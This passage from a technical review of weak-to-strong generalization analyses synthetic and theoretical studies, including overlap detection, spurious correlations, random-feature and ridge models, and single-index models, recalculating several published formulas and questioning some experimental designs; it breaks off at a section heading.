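Shin and colleagues describe three regimes, which depend on the number of overlapping examples. With very few, the student struggles to learn the hard pattern and may do worse than its supervisor even on easy examples. With more, its accuracy on hard-only examples rises steeply. With more still, it approaches its strong ceiling. The results by example type mostly fit the table, as the student improved most on hard-only examples and less on overlapping ones. On easy-only examples, it started below the supervisor and then approached it.

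The student trained only on overlapping examples, so the experiment varied their number while their density in the student's data stayed at 100%. To check whether any extra data would have had the same effect, Shin and colleagues also trained students on growing sets of easy-only or hard-only examples, and neither produced weak-to-strong generalization. The design guarantees this result, because easy-only examples lack the hard pattern and the labels on hard-only examples are unrelated to it. The curves are informative about where one regime ends and the next begins, because the design does not determine those boundaries.

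The design also implies a fourth regime that Shin and colleagues do not discuss. The supervisor's labels depend only on the easy block, so a logistic student can fit them perfectly by giving the hard block no weight. With few labels, many other rules fit about as well, and the hard block helps because it is correlated with the label. With unlimited labels, only the supervisor's own rule fits them all, so accuracy on hard-only examples would fall back to 50% unless a penalty on large weights kept the student from fitting the labels so closely. This may be why the same kind of blind spot produced a large gain here and almost none in the SciQ experiment.

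Shin and colleagues also prove a bound on the student's error on hard-only examples, using Lang and colleagues' expansion condition. For a student that is right everywhere, the bound is $2e_2(1-c)$, where $c$ measures the expansion from overlapping to hard-only examples. This is below the supervisor's error $e_2$ only if $c > 1/2$. Every term in the bound is conditional on the type of example, so the share of overlapping examples does not appear in it and can matter only through its effect on training. The simulation never measures $c$, so it tests the proposed mechanism but not the theorem.

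### Scoring an overlap detector

Shin and colleagues estimate overlap on real data with a two-step algorithm. They first sort the examples by the supervisor's confidence and class those below an abrupt change in the scores as hard-only. They then measure how similar each remaining example is to the hard-only ones, using the largest absolute inner product, and class the most similar as overlapping.

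A synthetic testbed is ideal for scoring this algorithm because the experimenter chose the type of every example and could count the mistakes. Shin and colleagues do not report such a score. They give a theoretical argument for each step, but little about their own simulation follows from either argument.

They argue that the confidence step detects hard-only examples perfectly because their easy block is all zeros, which leaves the supervisor exactly 50% confident. But in the Gaussian data that block contains noise. With means between 0 and 1, a supervisor that had learned the easy pattern perfectly would be at least 83% confident on about half the hard-only examples. A cut-off at 83% would miss those examples and also misclassify more than a quarter of the easy-only examples as hard-only.

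For the similarity step, they bound the probability that an easy-only example is at least as similar to a hard-only example as an overlapping one is. Let $m$ be the squared length of the hard block's mean, $v$ the noise variance and $d$ the total number of dimensions. The bound is

$$\exp\left(-\min\left(\frac{3m^2}{16dv^2 + 18vm},\ \frac{m}{8v}\right)\right).$$

With $d = 40$, $v = 5$ and $m = 6.7$, the upper bound on the probability is 99%. A normal approximation puts the actual probability at about 44%, so a single comparison is only slightly better than a coin toss. The algorithm uses the largest of many comparisons, which could be more or less accurate than a single one.

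Shin and colleagues tested how much detection errors matter by deliberately replacing a fraction of the student's overlapping examples with examples of another type. Hard-only replacements did the most damage, because their labels are close to random. Easy-only replacements did little harm at low rates, but at 30% or more they made the student rely too heavily on the easy block, as the copying argument would predict. Easy-only examples reward the student for using the supervisor's features but not for using others.

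The closest thing to a detection score comes from a test with five data sources, with overlap densities of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 80%. In each of 50 rounds, the algorithm chose a source, received 100 examples and updated its estimate of that source's density. It increasingly chose the 80% source, and the resulting students did better than those trained on randomly chosen sources. This shows that the detector can rank sources that differ greatly. But the remaining examples in each source were split evenly between easy-only and hard-only, so hard-only examples made up just 10% of the best source, compared with at least 40% of each of the others. The confidence step alone might have identified the best source.

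### A supervisor trained on unbalanced groups

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies supervisors that rely on a misleading feature. A spurious correlation is a pattern that accompanies the label in the training data without determining it, such as a water background in photos of waterbirds. Examples that fit the pattern form the majority group, and those that break it form the minority group.

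Liu and colleagues separately set the minority share in the labelled data that train the supervisor, $\eta_\ell$, and in the unlabelled data that the supervisor labels for the student, $\eta_u$. The minority share in the test data is $\eta_t$.

The theory uses linear regression. The true label depends only on core features, which represent the bird. A separate group feature, centred on a different point in each group, represents whether the background is typical. Each model receives the core features and their products with its own version of the group feature, which represent the background. Both models can express the correct rule, which gives these products no weight.

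With unlimited labels, the supervisor would learn this rule exactly. Its lean is accidental weight on the background, which comes from training on a limited number of noisy labels. The lean averages to zero over many possible labelled samples, but the student learns from only one supervisor, so for the student the lean is fixed.

Suppose the student's version of the group feature is unrelated to the supervisor's. The student cannot represent the supervisor's background term, so it averages that term over the backgrounds in its own data and adds the result to its weights on the bird. If the two minority shares are equal, this does little harm, because a regression is most accurate near the average of the data used to fit it. If they differ, the student's weights absorb some of the lean, and more unlabelled data will not remove it.

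For this case, with unlimited unlabelled data, Liu and colleagues' formulas give a gain proportional to

$$k + \left[(\eta_t - \eta_\ell)^2 - (\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2\right] M.$$

Here $k$ is the number of group features the supervisor uses, and $M$ is the squared distance between the two groups in those features, divided by the noise variance. The gain is positive when the minority share is the same in the supervisor's and student's data. As the two shares move apart, the gain falls with the square of the difference and can become negative. In Liu and colleagues' example, the minority group makes up 40% of the supervisor's data, 10% of the student's and 50% of the test data, and the student does worse than its supervisor if $M$ is greater than $12.5k$.

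However, the derivation contains a mistake that changes this prediction. If a fraction $\eta$ of examples have a group feature centred on $\mu$ and the rest have one centred on zero, the feature's average square is the noise variance plus $\eta\mu^2$. Liu and colleagues use $\eta^2\mu^2$ instead of $\eta\mu^2$, which leaves out the spread between the groups. The table compares the published formula with a recalculation that includes this spread. The comparison assumes one supervisor group feature, $M = 20$, a balanced test, many more labels than features, and a student whose own group feature is the same in both groups.

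| Minority share, supervisor's data | Minority share, student's data | Gain, published formula | Gain, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 40% | 10% | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 10% | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 50% | 1.0 | 2.1 |

The gain is still largest when the supervisor's and student's data have the same minority share. Under these assumptions, however, the recalculated gain is positive for every pair of minority shares up to one half, so the predicted failure no longer occurs. The gain can still be negative on the majority group alone, and is −0.7 there when the minority share is 10% in the supervisor's data and 50% in the student's.

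Liu and colleagues report that their formulas closely matched simulations with 2,048 core features. The simulated gain peaked where the student's minority share was about equal to the supervisor's, for supervisors trained with minority shares of 10% and 50%. The gain was smaller when the student had fewer unlabelled examples. This agreement does not rule out the mistake, because a simulation that made the same mistake, drawing every group feature around the overall average $\eta\mu$ instead of around two separate centres, would also match the formulas.

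The image experiments do not depend on the formula. Liu and colleagues used four datasets with known groups. Waterbirds pairs bird types with backgrounds, BFFHQ pairs age with gender, ImageNet-9 pairs objects with backgrounds, and BG-COCO, which they created, pairs cats and dogs with indoor and outdoor scenes. The original minority shares are between 0 and 5%. They formed ten supervisor–student pairs from five pretrained vision models. They froze each model's representation and trained only the final classifier, so the features were real and the experimenters controlled the group shares.

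When the supervisor had trained on balanced data, raising the minority share in the student's data from zero increased the gain in average accuracy in 36 of 40 cases (ten pairs on each of four datasets). When the supervisor had trained on the original, unbalanced data, raising the student's minority share to one half reduced the gain in 32 of 40. ImageNet-9 has no clearly defined worst group, so the results for worst-group accuracy cover only the 30 cases from the other three datasets. The gain in worst-group accuracy increased in 29 of them with the balanced supervisor and fell in 22 with the unbalanced one.

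The second result is surprising because balancing the data is a natural way to stop a model from relying on the background. The likely explanation is that a supervisor that relies on the background mislabels many minority examples, so adding more of them to the student's data adds wrong labels that all follow the same pattern. The experiment could easily have failed, since real image features and classification need not behave as a linear regression model predicts. The evidence is weaker than 40 separate tests would provide because the pairs are all drawn from the same five models.

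Liu and colleagues then tried to repair the damage without using group labels. They retrained each student on the examples where it was most confident, with a loss that penalises disagreement with a wrong label less heavily than the ordinary loss does. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. With an unbalanced supervisor and balanced student data, the confident examples came almost entirely from the majority group. Selecting examples mattered more than changing the loss. Compared with the full method, retraining on all the examples lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, while using the ordinary loss lowered it by at most 1 point. The selection brings the student's minority share closer to the supervisor's, which should help according to the theory, but it also removes wrong labels, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

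### Errors that both models share

A planted error has no connection to the student's own weaknesses unless the designer creates one. Randomly flipped labels, for example, are unrelated to what the student finds difficult. In Shin and colleagues' design, the student sees everything the supervisor misses and has no blind spot of its own. Both choices make a gain easier to get.

In Liu and colleagues' model, the designer controls this connection by setting how similar the student's group features are to the supervisor's. If the features are identical, the student can reproduce the supervisor's lean completely and the gain is zero. Simulated gains fell as the similarity rose, but most of the simulations used a low similarity, which favours the student.

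A weakness that only the student has can also eliminate the gain. Suppose neither model's training data contain any minority examples, and the supervisor's group feature is the same in both groups. The student's feature is an equal mixture of the supervisor's feature and another that differs between the groups. During training, the student copies part of the supervisor's accidental lean through this mixture. On a balanced test, the supervisor's error is 2 in the units of the table and the student's is $1.5 + M/8$, where $M$ now measures the distance between the groups in the second feature, so the student does worse whenever $M$ is greater than 4. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' claim that equal minority shares always produce a gain if there are enough unlabelled data.

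Two language models pretrained on much the same text may well fail on the same examples. To represent this in Shin and colleagues' testbed, a designer would have to also hide part of the hard block from the student. The student could then learn only the part it still sees, and its accuracy would stay at chance on examples whose pattern lies entirely in the hidden part, however much overlap the data contained.

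## Linear and random-feature models whose errors can be calculated

When the supervisor and student are both simple enough, theory can predict exactly how much of the supervisor's error the student will copy. Linear regression is simple enough because its prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. So is a random-feature model, a two-layer neural network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, so that training adjusts only the last layer. For both, theory gives the student's average error as a number or a curve, which can be checked against a simulation.

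### Noise in directions that the student lacks

In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) study a supervisor that can express the true concept but learned it from noisy labels. They choose the concept, the noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the directions each model uses, where a direction is a weighted combination of the inputs. The supervisor uses $d_w$ directions and the student uses $d_s$, with $c$ in common. The supervisor trains on $n$ true labels with added noise, then labels $N$ new inputs for the student. Neither model has a penalty on large weights.

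If both models can express the concept, all the error comes from the noise. For Gaussian features, the average errors are

$$\text{supervisor: } \frac{\sigma^2 d_w}{n-d_w-1}, \qquad \text{student: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n-d_w-1}\left(c + \frac{d_s}{N}(d_w-c)\right).$$

In one case, the supervisor has 40 directions and the student has 20, 10 of which are shared. The data consist of 200 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples, the noise variance is 1, and the concept depends only on the shared directions.

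| Model | Calculation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 40/159 | 0.252 |
| Student trained on the 200 true labels | 20/179 | 0.112 |
| Student trained on 1,000 supervisor labels | (10 + 0.02 × 30)/159 | 0.067 |
| Strong ceiling, trained on 1,200 true labels | 20/1,200 | 0.017 |

Each of the supervisor's 40 weights contributes 1/159 to its error. The student can express the errors in the 10 shared directions, so it copies them in full, which adds 10/159 to its own error. The other 30 directions are independent of the student's inputs, so their errors act as random label noise with variance 30/159. Fitting 20 weights to 1,000 labels averages out all but 20/1,000 of that noise. Ten times as many supervisor labels would lower the student's error only to 0.063, because the errors in the shared directions don't average out.

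If the student's 20 directions were all among the supervisor's 40, its error would be 0.128. It would still beat the supervisor, but it would do better if trained on 200 true labels. If the student had all 40 of the supervisor's directions, the gain would be zero.

Dong and colleagues measure the student's error on the same inputs it was trained on. This makes little difference with 1,000 labels, but with 25 the formula gives an error of 0.21, while the error on fresh inputs would be about 1.0.

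The simulations used 100 directions for the student and 200 for the supervisor, and the results matched the predicted curves over 40 runs. With 10 shared directions and enough supervisor labels, the student beat both its supervisor and a student trained on the true labels that the supervisor had been trained on. With 90 shared directions, it beat only its supervisor. With the noise reduced to about the size of the part of the concept that the models could not express, the student could fail to beat its supervisor.

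However, the simulated concept is almost zero. Dong and colleagues draw a random unit vector with 20,000 entries and use only the first 300, scaled down further, which gives the concept an average square of about 0.0003, compared with a noise variance of 0.01. With 1,000 true labels, noise alone gives the supervisor an error of 0.0025, eight times that of a model that always predicts zero. In the run with 10 shared directions, those directions account for less than 2% of the concept, so even a perfect student could hardly do better than predicting zero. The simulation confirms how noise passes from supervisor to student, but the student learns almost nothing about the concept.

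This is partly a consequence of the theory. If two models share no directions, the only concept both can express exactly is zero. Dong and colleagues illustrate low overlap with a car whose brand one model recognises from the logo and another from the design. But logo and design are correlated because both depend on the brand, so the two models' features would overlap.

They also trained models to estimate people's ages from photographs, using five image networks as supervisors, and report that students did better when the overlap was smaller. They estimated the overlap by matching the two models' features through a random matrix. On average, this gives $d_s d_w$ divided by the size of the larger feature layer, regardless of what the models share, so the experiment does not test the effect of overlap. Their other result on these photographs does not depend on this estimate. When they added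 noise to the true ages, students recovered more of the gap between supervisor and ceiling, as the theory predicts.

### Fitting every label and still improving

Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, give the student every feature that the supervisor has, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The label is the sign of one planted Gaussian feature. That feature belongs to a small group with larger variance than the rest, and the student's version of the features favours this group more strongly. Both models have many more features than training labels and use the smallest weights that fit every label, so the student fits all of the supervisor's wrong labels too.

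This does little harm if the favoured features stand out enough. A small weight on a high-variance feature has a large effect, so the fit relies on the feature that determines the label. It accommodates the wrong labels through tiny weights on thousands of ordinary features, which mostly cancel out on new inputs. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of the true feature's contribution to everything else in the student's score, the student's accuracy is

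$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\lambda.$$

In Wu and Sahai's model, the supervisor trains on $n$ true labels and the student trains on $n^u$ labels from the supervisor. As $n$ grows, the supervisor's accuracy tends to 50%, while the student's tends to 100% if $u$ is above a threshold and to 50% if it is below. The student would gain nothing if it had the same features as its supervisor, so the improvement requires student features that favour the signal more strongly.

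They simulated this with $n = 50$. In the setting where the theory predicts success, the student has 2,500 features, and the favoured ones have about 26 times the variance of the others. The supervisor's ratio is about 1, so its favoured features have almost no extra variance. In the setting where the theory predicts failure, the student's ratio is only about 1.6. The supervisor stayed close to chance, and the student's accuracy rose with more labels.

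This check is looser than Dong and colleagues' because the theory predicts a jump from 50% to 100%, but the simulation shows a gradual rise. With $n = 50$, the theorem covers the successful setting only when there are between 50 and about 109 supervisor labels. Wu and Sahai attribute the missing jump partly to slow convergence. They also expect the student to start imitating its supervisor once the labels far outnumber the features.

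*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has an example of benign overfitting with exact errors. The true label $y$ has variance 1. The supervisor sees a noisy version of it, $\sqrt{0.6}\,y + \sqrt{0.4}\,\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is independent noise, and the student sees $y$ itself. Both also have many irrelevant features. The supervisor's best prediction is $0.6y$ plus a multiple of $\zeta$, and its error of 0.4 has two parts:

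- 0.16 from predicting $0.6y$ instead of $y$;
- 0.24 from the noise $\zeta$.

The student fits the supervisor's labels almost perfectly on its training inputs, so its misfit there is close to zero. On new inputs it predicts about $0.6y$, with an error of 0.16 and a misfit of 0.24. The misfit on new inputs equals the gain, as it must under the projection argument. Someone who measured misfit only on the training inputs would conclude that the student had copied its supervisor.

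### Early stopping and the limit on gain

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) use random-feature networks for both supervisor and student, with the student much wider. The supervisor trains on unlimited true labels, so its errors come only from its small number of features, not from noise. The student has enough features to copy the supervisor completely, but they stop its training early.

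Scale the concept so that its average square is 1, and let $L$ be the supervisor's error. Because the supervisor is the best fit its features allow, its labels consist of $(1-L)$ times the concept plus a spurious part with average square $L(1-L)$. Its error is therefore

$$L = L^2 + L(1-L).$$

A student that learned the first part of the labels and none of the spurious part would have error $L^2$.

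Early stopping can come close to this because the student learns some components faster than others. After time $t$, it has learned a fraction $1-e^{-\psi t}$ of a component, where $\psi$ depends on the component and on the features. Suppose the supervisor's error is 0.1, and $\psi$ is 1 for the concept and 0.01 for the spurious part. At $t = 5$, the student has learned 99% of the concept's share of the labels but only 5% of the spurious part, and its error is 0.011. By $t = 500$, it has learned nearly all of both, and its error has risen to 0.099.

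The planted quantities are the distribution of the inputs, the concept and the two widths. Medvedev and colleagues prove that the student's error can be as low as roughly $L^{1.49}$ for ReLU networks (whose units output zero for negative inputs) and $L^2$ for linear ones. In their simulations, the fitted exponents were 1.85 for ReLU networks and 2.03 for linear ones. The linear result is close to the prediction, but the higher ReLU exponent suggests that the proof understates the improvement for those networks.

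*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) obtains the exponent 2 for ReLU networks too, when the concept is a single spherical harmonic (a wave-like pattern on a sphere). The result assumes that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, and the formulas closely matched simulated training. If the concept mixes several harmonics, the improvement can be smaller, because each harmonic needs a different stopping time. The best stopping time depends on the planted concept's $\psi$, which nobody would know on a natural task.

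Medvedev and colleagues also prove that the student's error is at least $\frac{3}{4}L^2$. A short geometric argument gives the same constant. An early-stopped student keeps between none and all of each component of its supervisor's labels. As a point in the space of functions, it must therefore lie inside a ball whose diameter runs from the zero function to the supervisor. The squared distance from the true concept to this ball is

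$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\sqrt{1+3L}-\sqrt{1-L}\right)^2,$$

which is never less than $\frac{3}{4}L^2$ and equals it at $L = 2/3$. So a supervisor with an error of 0.1 cannot produce a student with an error below 0.0075, however wide the student is.

The argument holds only if the supervisor is the best fit its features allow and the student starts from zero. The limit fails without the first condition, because the student's error can be close to zero if the supervisor's labels are the exact concept plus a large error that the student learns very slowly. A pretrained student does not start from zero, so the limit may not apply to language models.

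### Penalties on large weights

The penalty in ridge regression can have much the same effect as early stopping. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give supervisor and student identical features, so the two differ only in their penalties and training data. The concept is a random set of 500 weights whose squares sum to about 1. The supervisor fits 2,000 labels with noise variance 1, for which the best penalty is $\sigma^2 d/n = 0.25$, where $d$ is the number of weights. The student then fits 2,000 supervisor labels. Moniri and Hassani's formulas give these errors, not counting noise in the test labels:

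| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Supervisor with no penalty | 0.333 |
| Its student, with the best penalty for the student | 0.263 |
| Supervisor with the best penalty | 0.236 |

When the supervisor is trained without a penalty, its weights are too large because they fit noise, and the student's penalty shrinks them. With unlimited supervisor labels, the best student would multiply every supervisor prediction by 0.75, for an error of 0.25. Anyone could make the same correction without training a second model.

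Moniri and Hassani prove that the student cannot beat a supervisor whose penalty is at or above the best value. When the penalty equals the best value, the supervisor already makes the best possible predictions from its labels, because the concept's weights are random with no preferred direction. The student cannot improve on these predictions because it has no other information about the concept. Simulations averaged over ten runs closely matched the predicted difference in error across a wide range of penalties.

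The result is more complicated when the student has fewer labels than weights, and the theorem as printed is wrong in this case. Moniri and Hassani simulate it with 416 student labels and a noise variance of 4. Without a penalty, the supervisor's error is 1.33, which is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. A student with a huge penalty predicts almost zero and so beats the supervisor, but under the printed condition no student can. Their error formula, which the simulations support, implies that a student can beat the supervisor when the supervisor's penalty is below about 0.33. The best penalty in this setting is 1.

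In a second design, the student's penalty applies only weakly to one direction, which has correlation $\zeta$ with the concept and represents what the student learned in pre-training. This student can beat even a supervisor with the best penalty. With 2,000 supervisor labels and $\zeta = 0.98$, the formula gives the student an error of about 0.09, compared with the supervisor's 0.236. Moniri and Hassani report that a student with a small $\zeta$ never beats the supervisor, but by their formula any correlation above zero is enough here if the student's penalty is small.

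Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* whether a student can also improve the scaling law, the rate at which error falls as the supervisor gets more true labels. They set how quickly the feature variances and the concept's weights decline across successive directions, and let the widths, penalties and number of student labels scale as powers of $n$, the number of true labels. In effect, each model fits its strongest $n^z$ directions, where $z$ depends on whichever of its penalty, width and number of labels is most restrictive. The student can improve the scaling law only if its $z$ is lower than the supervisor's.

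Suppose the feature variances fall as $k^{-2}$ and the concept's squared weights as $k^{-3}$, where $k$ numbers the directions. A very wide supervisor trained on $n$ true labels with almost no penalty fits about $n$ directions, so it keeps fitting noise as $n$ grows and its error stops falling. A student that fits only $n^{1/3}$ directions has an error proportional to $n^{-2/3}$, provided it has enough features and at least $n$ labels from the supervisor. Increasing $n$ by a factor of 1,000 therefore cuts the student's error by a factor of 100 but leaves the supervisor's unchanged.

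The scaling law can also improve when the supervisor's labels are free of noise and its error comes mainly from its small width. If the concept's squared weights fall as $k^{-5}$, a supervisor with $n^{0.3}$ features that fits $n^{0.2}$ directions has an error proportional to $n^{-0.5}$, while a student with $n^{0.45}$ features that fits $n^{0.15}$ directions reaches $n^{-0.6}$. The student has to be wider than its supervisor in this case, but narrower when the gain comes from removing noise and supervisor labels are unlimited.

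In Wu and colleagues' analysis, no student improves on the scaling law of a supervisor whose settings, including its width, are optimally tuned. This does not contradict Medvedev and colleagues, whose supervisor has the best weights for a fixed, small width.

Their simulations used 20,000 input dimensions and 25 runs for each setting. The predicted curves matched the simulations in all three cases: a supervisor limited by noise, one limited by width, and one with the best penalty, which no student improved on. The proof does not guarantee this precision everywhere, because its error bound can be larger than the student's error. The formulas also tracked the student's error on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, after Wu and colleagues had estimated the concept and feature variances from a large sample. So the formulas can work on real inputs, at least when the models are still random-feature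 networks.

### The source of the gain

The obstacle to copying the supervisor differs from study to study.

| Study | What limits copying | When the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | The student lacks some of the supervisor's directions | The student has all of them |
| Wu and Sahai | The smallest weights that fit the labels favour the true feature | Labels far outnumber features (expected, not proved) |
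| Medvedev and colleagues | Training stops early | Training continues indefinitely |
| Moniri and Hassani, same features and ordinary penalty | The student's penalty shrinks its weights | The supervisor already has the best penalty |
| Wu and colleagues | The student fits fewer directions | The supervisor has the best width and penalty (for the scaling law) |

Different obstacles can produce the same numbers. In the example with $\zeta$, the supervisor's error was 0.4 and the student's was its square, 0.16. In the setting of Medvedev and colleagues, a student that stopped training at the ideal moment could also reduce the error from 0.4 to about 0.16. The first student trains to convergence but has no access to the noise that was available to its supervisor, while the second could represent all of its supervisor's errors but stops before learning them. If a language model's error fell from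 0.4 to 0.16, either explanation would fit the result.

The accounts predict different results if the experiment changes. Training for longer should eliminate a gain that comes from early stopping, but not one that comes from the student lacking some of its supervisor's directions. More supervisor labels should help a student that lacks those directions, but eventually harm one that depends on having more features than labels. A better penalty for the supervisor should remove the kind of gain that Moniri and Hassani found with identical features, but should matter much less if the student has relevant knowledge of its own.

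Even these tests may not identify one mechanism for a given model. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyses convolutional networks, which learn new features during training, and finds that the mechanism depends on the amount of data. The student can improve through benign overfitting when data are scarce, while early stopping helps when data are plentiful.

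## Setting a hidden direction and simulating pre-training

The student's features stay fixed in these linear and random-feature models. Fine-tuning a pretrained language model changes its features, and what the model learns may depend on its starting point after pre-training. To study this, theorists set a hidden direction that the student has to learn and choose how close to it the student starts.

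### A label that depends on one direction

In a single-index model, the label depends on the input only through its position along one direction:

$$y = f(v_*^\top x).$$

Here $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, $v_*$ is the hidden direction (a vector of length 1), and $f$ is a fixed curve, not the final layer of a network. A student that uses the same curve learns by turning its direction towards $v_*$. If the two directions have correlation $c$, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2-2c}$, which is 0 when they coincide and about 1.41 when they are at right angles.

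A random direction in 200 dimensions typically has a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{200} = 0.07$ with the true direction. How hard it is to improve from there depends on the information exponent of $f$. The exponent is 1 if $f$ has an overall linear trend, 2 if it has a quadratic trend but no linear one, and 3 or more if it has neither. Formally, it is the degree of the lowest non-constant term when $f$ is written as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under a normal distribution. With exponent $p$ and correlation $c$, the average training update towards the true direction is proportional to $c^{p-1}$. For $p = 3$ and $c = 0.07$, this factor is 0.005, and the update is much smaller than the noise from individual examples. A student that trains on one example at a time in $d$ dimensions then needs on the order of $d^{p-1}$ examples.

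These figures are for inputs that vary equally in all directions. In a spiked model, inputs vary more along one direction $v$, called the spike, where the variance is $1+\lambda$ instead of 1. The experimenter sets the signal strength $\lambda$ and the alignment $\rho$ between $v$ and $v_*$, the same two settings that *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) uses for a different kind of network. When the spike is aligned with $v_*$, the student can learn something about the concept from unlabeled inputs.

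It does not always help, though. Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* that a randomly started student can stay almost at right angles to the true direction $v_*$ forever, even with unlimited data and a spike exactly along $v_*$. Turning towards the spike makes the student's outputs larger, which increases the squared error before the outputs become useful for predicting the label. Dividing by the spread of the inputs along the student's direction, much as batch normalisation does, solves the problem. With a large enough spike, the number of examples needed then no longer depends on the information exponent.

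### Principal component analysis as pre-training

Yao and colleagues simulate pre-training with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variance in unlabelled inputs. PCA determines this direction only up to sign, so the student starts from whichever sign fits the supervisor's labels better. The supervisor labels each input $x$ with $f(v_w^\top x)$, where $v_w$ is a fixed direction whose correlation with the truth is $\gamma$. The student takes one gradient step on each fresh example and then rescales its direction to length 1.

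An adapted version of an earlier theorem shows that, without pre-training, the student learns essentially nothing if the exponent is at least 3 and the number of examples grows only in proportion to $d$. This holds even when the student is trained on true labels, so the strong ceiling is worse than the supervisor.

With pre-training, the student can start inside a basin around the truth, where true labels pull it back with a force of at least $\mu$ times its distance from $v_*$. The basin contains all directions whose correlation with the truth is at least $\tau$. The supervisor's bias $\phi$ is a limit on how far the average gradient from its labels can differ from the average gradient from true labels. The theorem has four conditions:

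1. The spike is detectable: $\lambda > \sqrt{\dfrac{1+\tau^2}{\alpha(1-\tau^2)}}$, where $\alpha$ is the number of unlabelled examples per dimension.
2. The alignment $\rho$ exceeds $\tau$ by enough to allow for errors in PCA.
3. The supervisor is informative: $\phi \le \mu\sqrt{(1-\tau)/2}$.
4. The learning rate is low enough that noise from single examples does not throw the student out of the basin.

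The student then stays in the basin with high probability. The bound on its squared distance from the truth moves from $2-2\tau$ towards $2\phi^2/\mu^2$ plus a term that depends on the learning rate.

In terms of distance, the theorem guarantees only that a student that starts closer to the truth than its supervisor stays closer. At the supervisor's direction, the supervisor's labels produce no gradient, so $\phi$ must be at least as large as the true gradient there. If the supervisor is in the basin at distance $D$ from the truth, that gradient is at least $\mu D$. The final bound is then at least $2D^2$ and the initial bound at least $D^2$, so the theorem cannot show that the student gets closer than its supervisor. If the supervisor is outside the basin, the student is closer from the start.

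### The four sweeps

Yao and colleagues tested each condition in simulations with 200 dimensions. The signal strength was 15 and the supervisor's correlation with the truth was 0.5, except when they were varying that setting. They ran PCA on 10,000 unlabelled examples, and the curve was $f(z) = z^3 - 3z$.

| Condition | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable spike | Signal strength, at several alignments | The student's distance from the truth stayed high below a threshold and dropped sharply above it, but with an alignment of 0.1 the student failed even when the signal was strong |
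| Aligned spike | Alignment, at several signal strengths | With a strength of 1 or more, the distance fell smoothly as alignment rose; with 0.05 it stayed near 1.41 |
| Informative supervisor | Supervisor's correlation with the truth, from 0.05 to 0.95 | The distance fell as the supervisor improved, but a poorly aligned student failed even with a very good supervisor |
| Low learning rate | Learning rate, from several starting points | At very low rates students stayed where they started; between 0.0001 and 0.001 all of them overtook the supervisor; above about 0.01 all ended near 1.4 |

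The first two results are mostly about PCA. With 50 unlabelled examples per dimension and a signal strength of 15, PCA finds the spike almost perfectly, with a correlation above 0.999. Before fine-tuning, a student with alignment $\rho$ is therefore at a distance of $\sqrt{2-2\rho}$ from the truth. The supervisor's correlation of 0.5 puts it at a distance of 1.0, so any student with an alignment above 0.5 is closer to the truth than the supervisor before it trains on any weak labels.

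The same problem affects the paper's two main simulations. In one, students with alignments from 0 to 1 trained for just 30 steps and beat the supervisor only above a critical alignment. Their distance from the truth fell from 1.41 at an alignment of 0 to nearly zero at 1. Untrained students would have had the same distances at 0 and 1, and would have begun to beat the supervisor at 0.5. Plotting them alongside the trained students would have shown what the weak labels contributed.

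In the other simulation, students trained for 2,000 steps from starting correlations of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The student that started at 0.1 never overtook the supervisor. Those that started at 0.7 and 0.9 were already well past the supervisor's level, at distances of 0.77 and 0.45, although Yao and colleagues describe them as breaking through it. With long training, errors gradually returned towards the supervisor's level, as we would expect when the supervisor's own direction fits its labels perfectly.

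In the learning-rate sweep, one student started at a correlation of 0.4 with the hidden direction, or a distance of 1.10. It started farther from that direction than the supervisor but still surpassed it. Good initialisation alone cannot explain this, so the weak labels must have helped.

### How much the weak labels can add

The design limits how large this help can be. The truth affects the student's training only through the spike, which shapes the inputs, and through the supervisor's direction, which determines the labels. Nothing in the data distinguishes between directions outside the plane containing these two. On average, then, the student cannot correlate with the truth better than the best direction in that plane. If the supervisor's error is unrelated to the spike's, that best correlation satisfies

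$$c_{\max}^2 = \frac{\rho^2+\gamma^2-2\rho^2\gamma^2}{1-\rho^2\gamma^2}.$$

For a supervisor with a correlation of 0.5, and therefore a distance of 1.00, this gives the following limits for students that start on the spike.

| Starting correlation | Starting distance | Best average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.34 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

The student and supervisor are imperfect estimates of the truth with unrelated errors, so a combination of the two is better than either. A student that starts at 0.4 and turns towards its supervisor gets closer to the truth than either of them was, provided it stops partway. The student can therefore overtake its supervisor without any basin around the truth. A student that starts at 0.1 can barely do so, since even perfect stopping would put it less than 1% ahead.

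A different design could make the limit looser or tighter. If the supervisor's error pointed in the same direction as the spike's, combining the two would help less. Yao and colleagues planted both directions, so they could have varied how closely the errors align, but they varied only how well each direction correlates with the truth.

### The supervisor's bias

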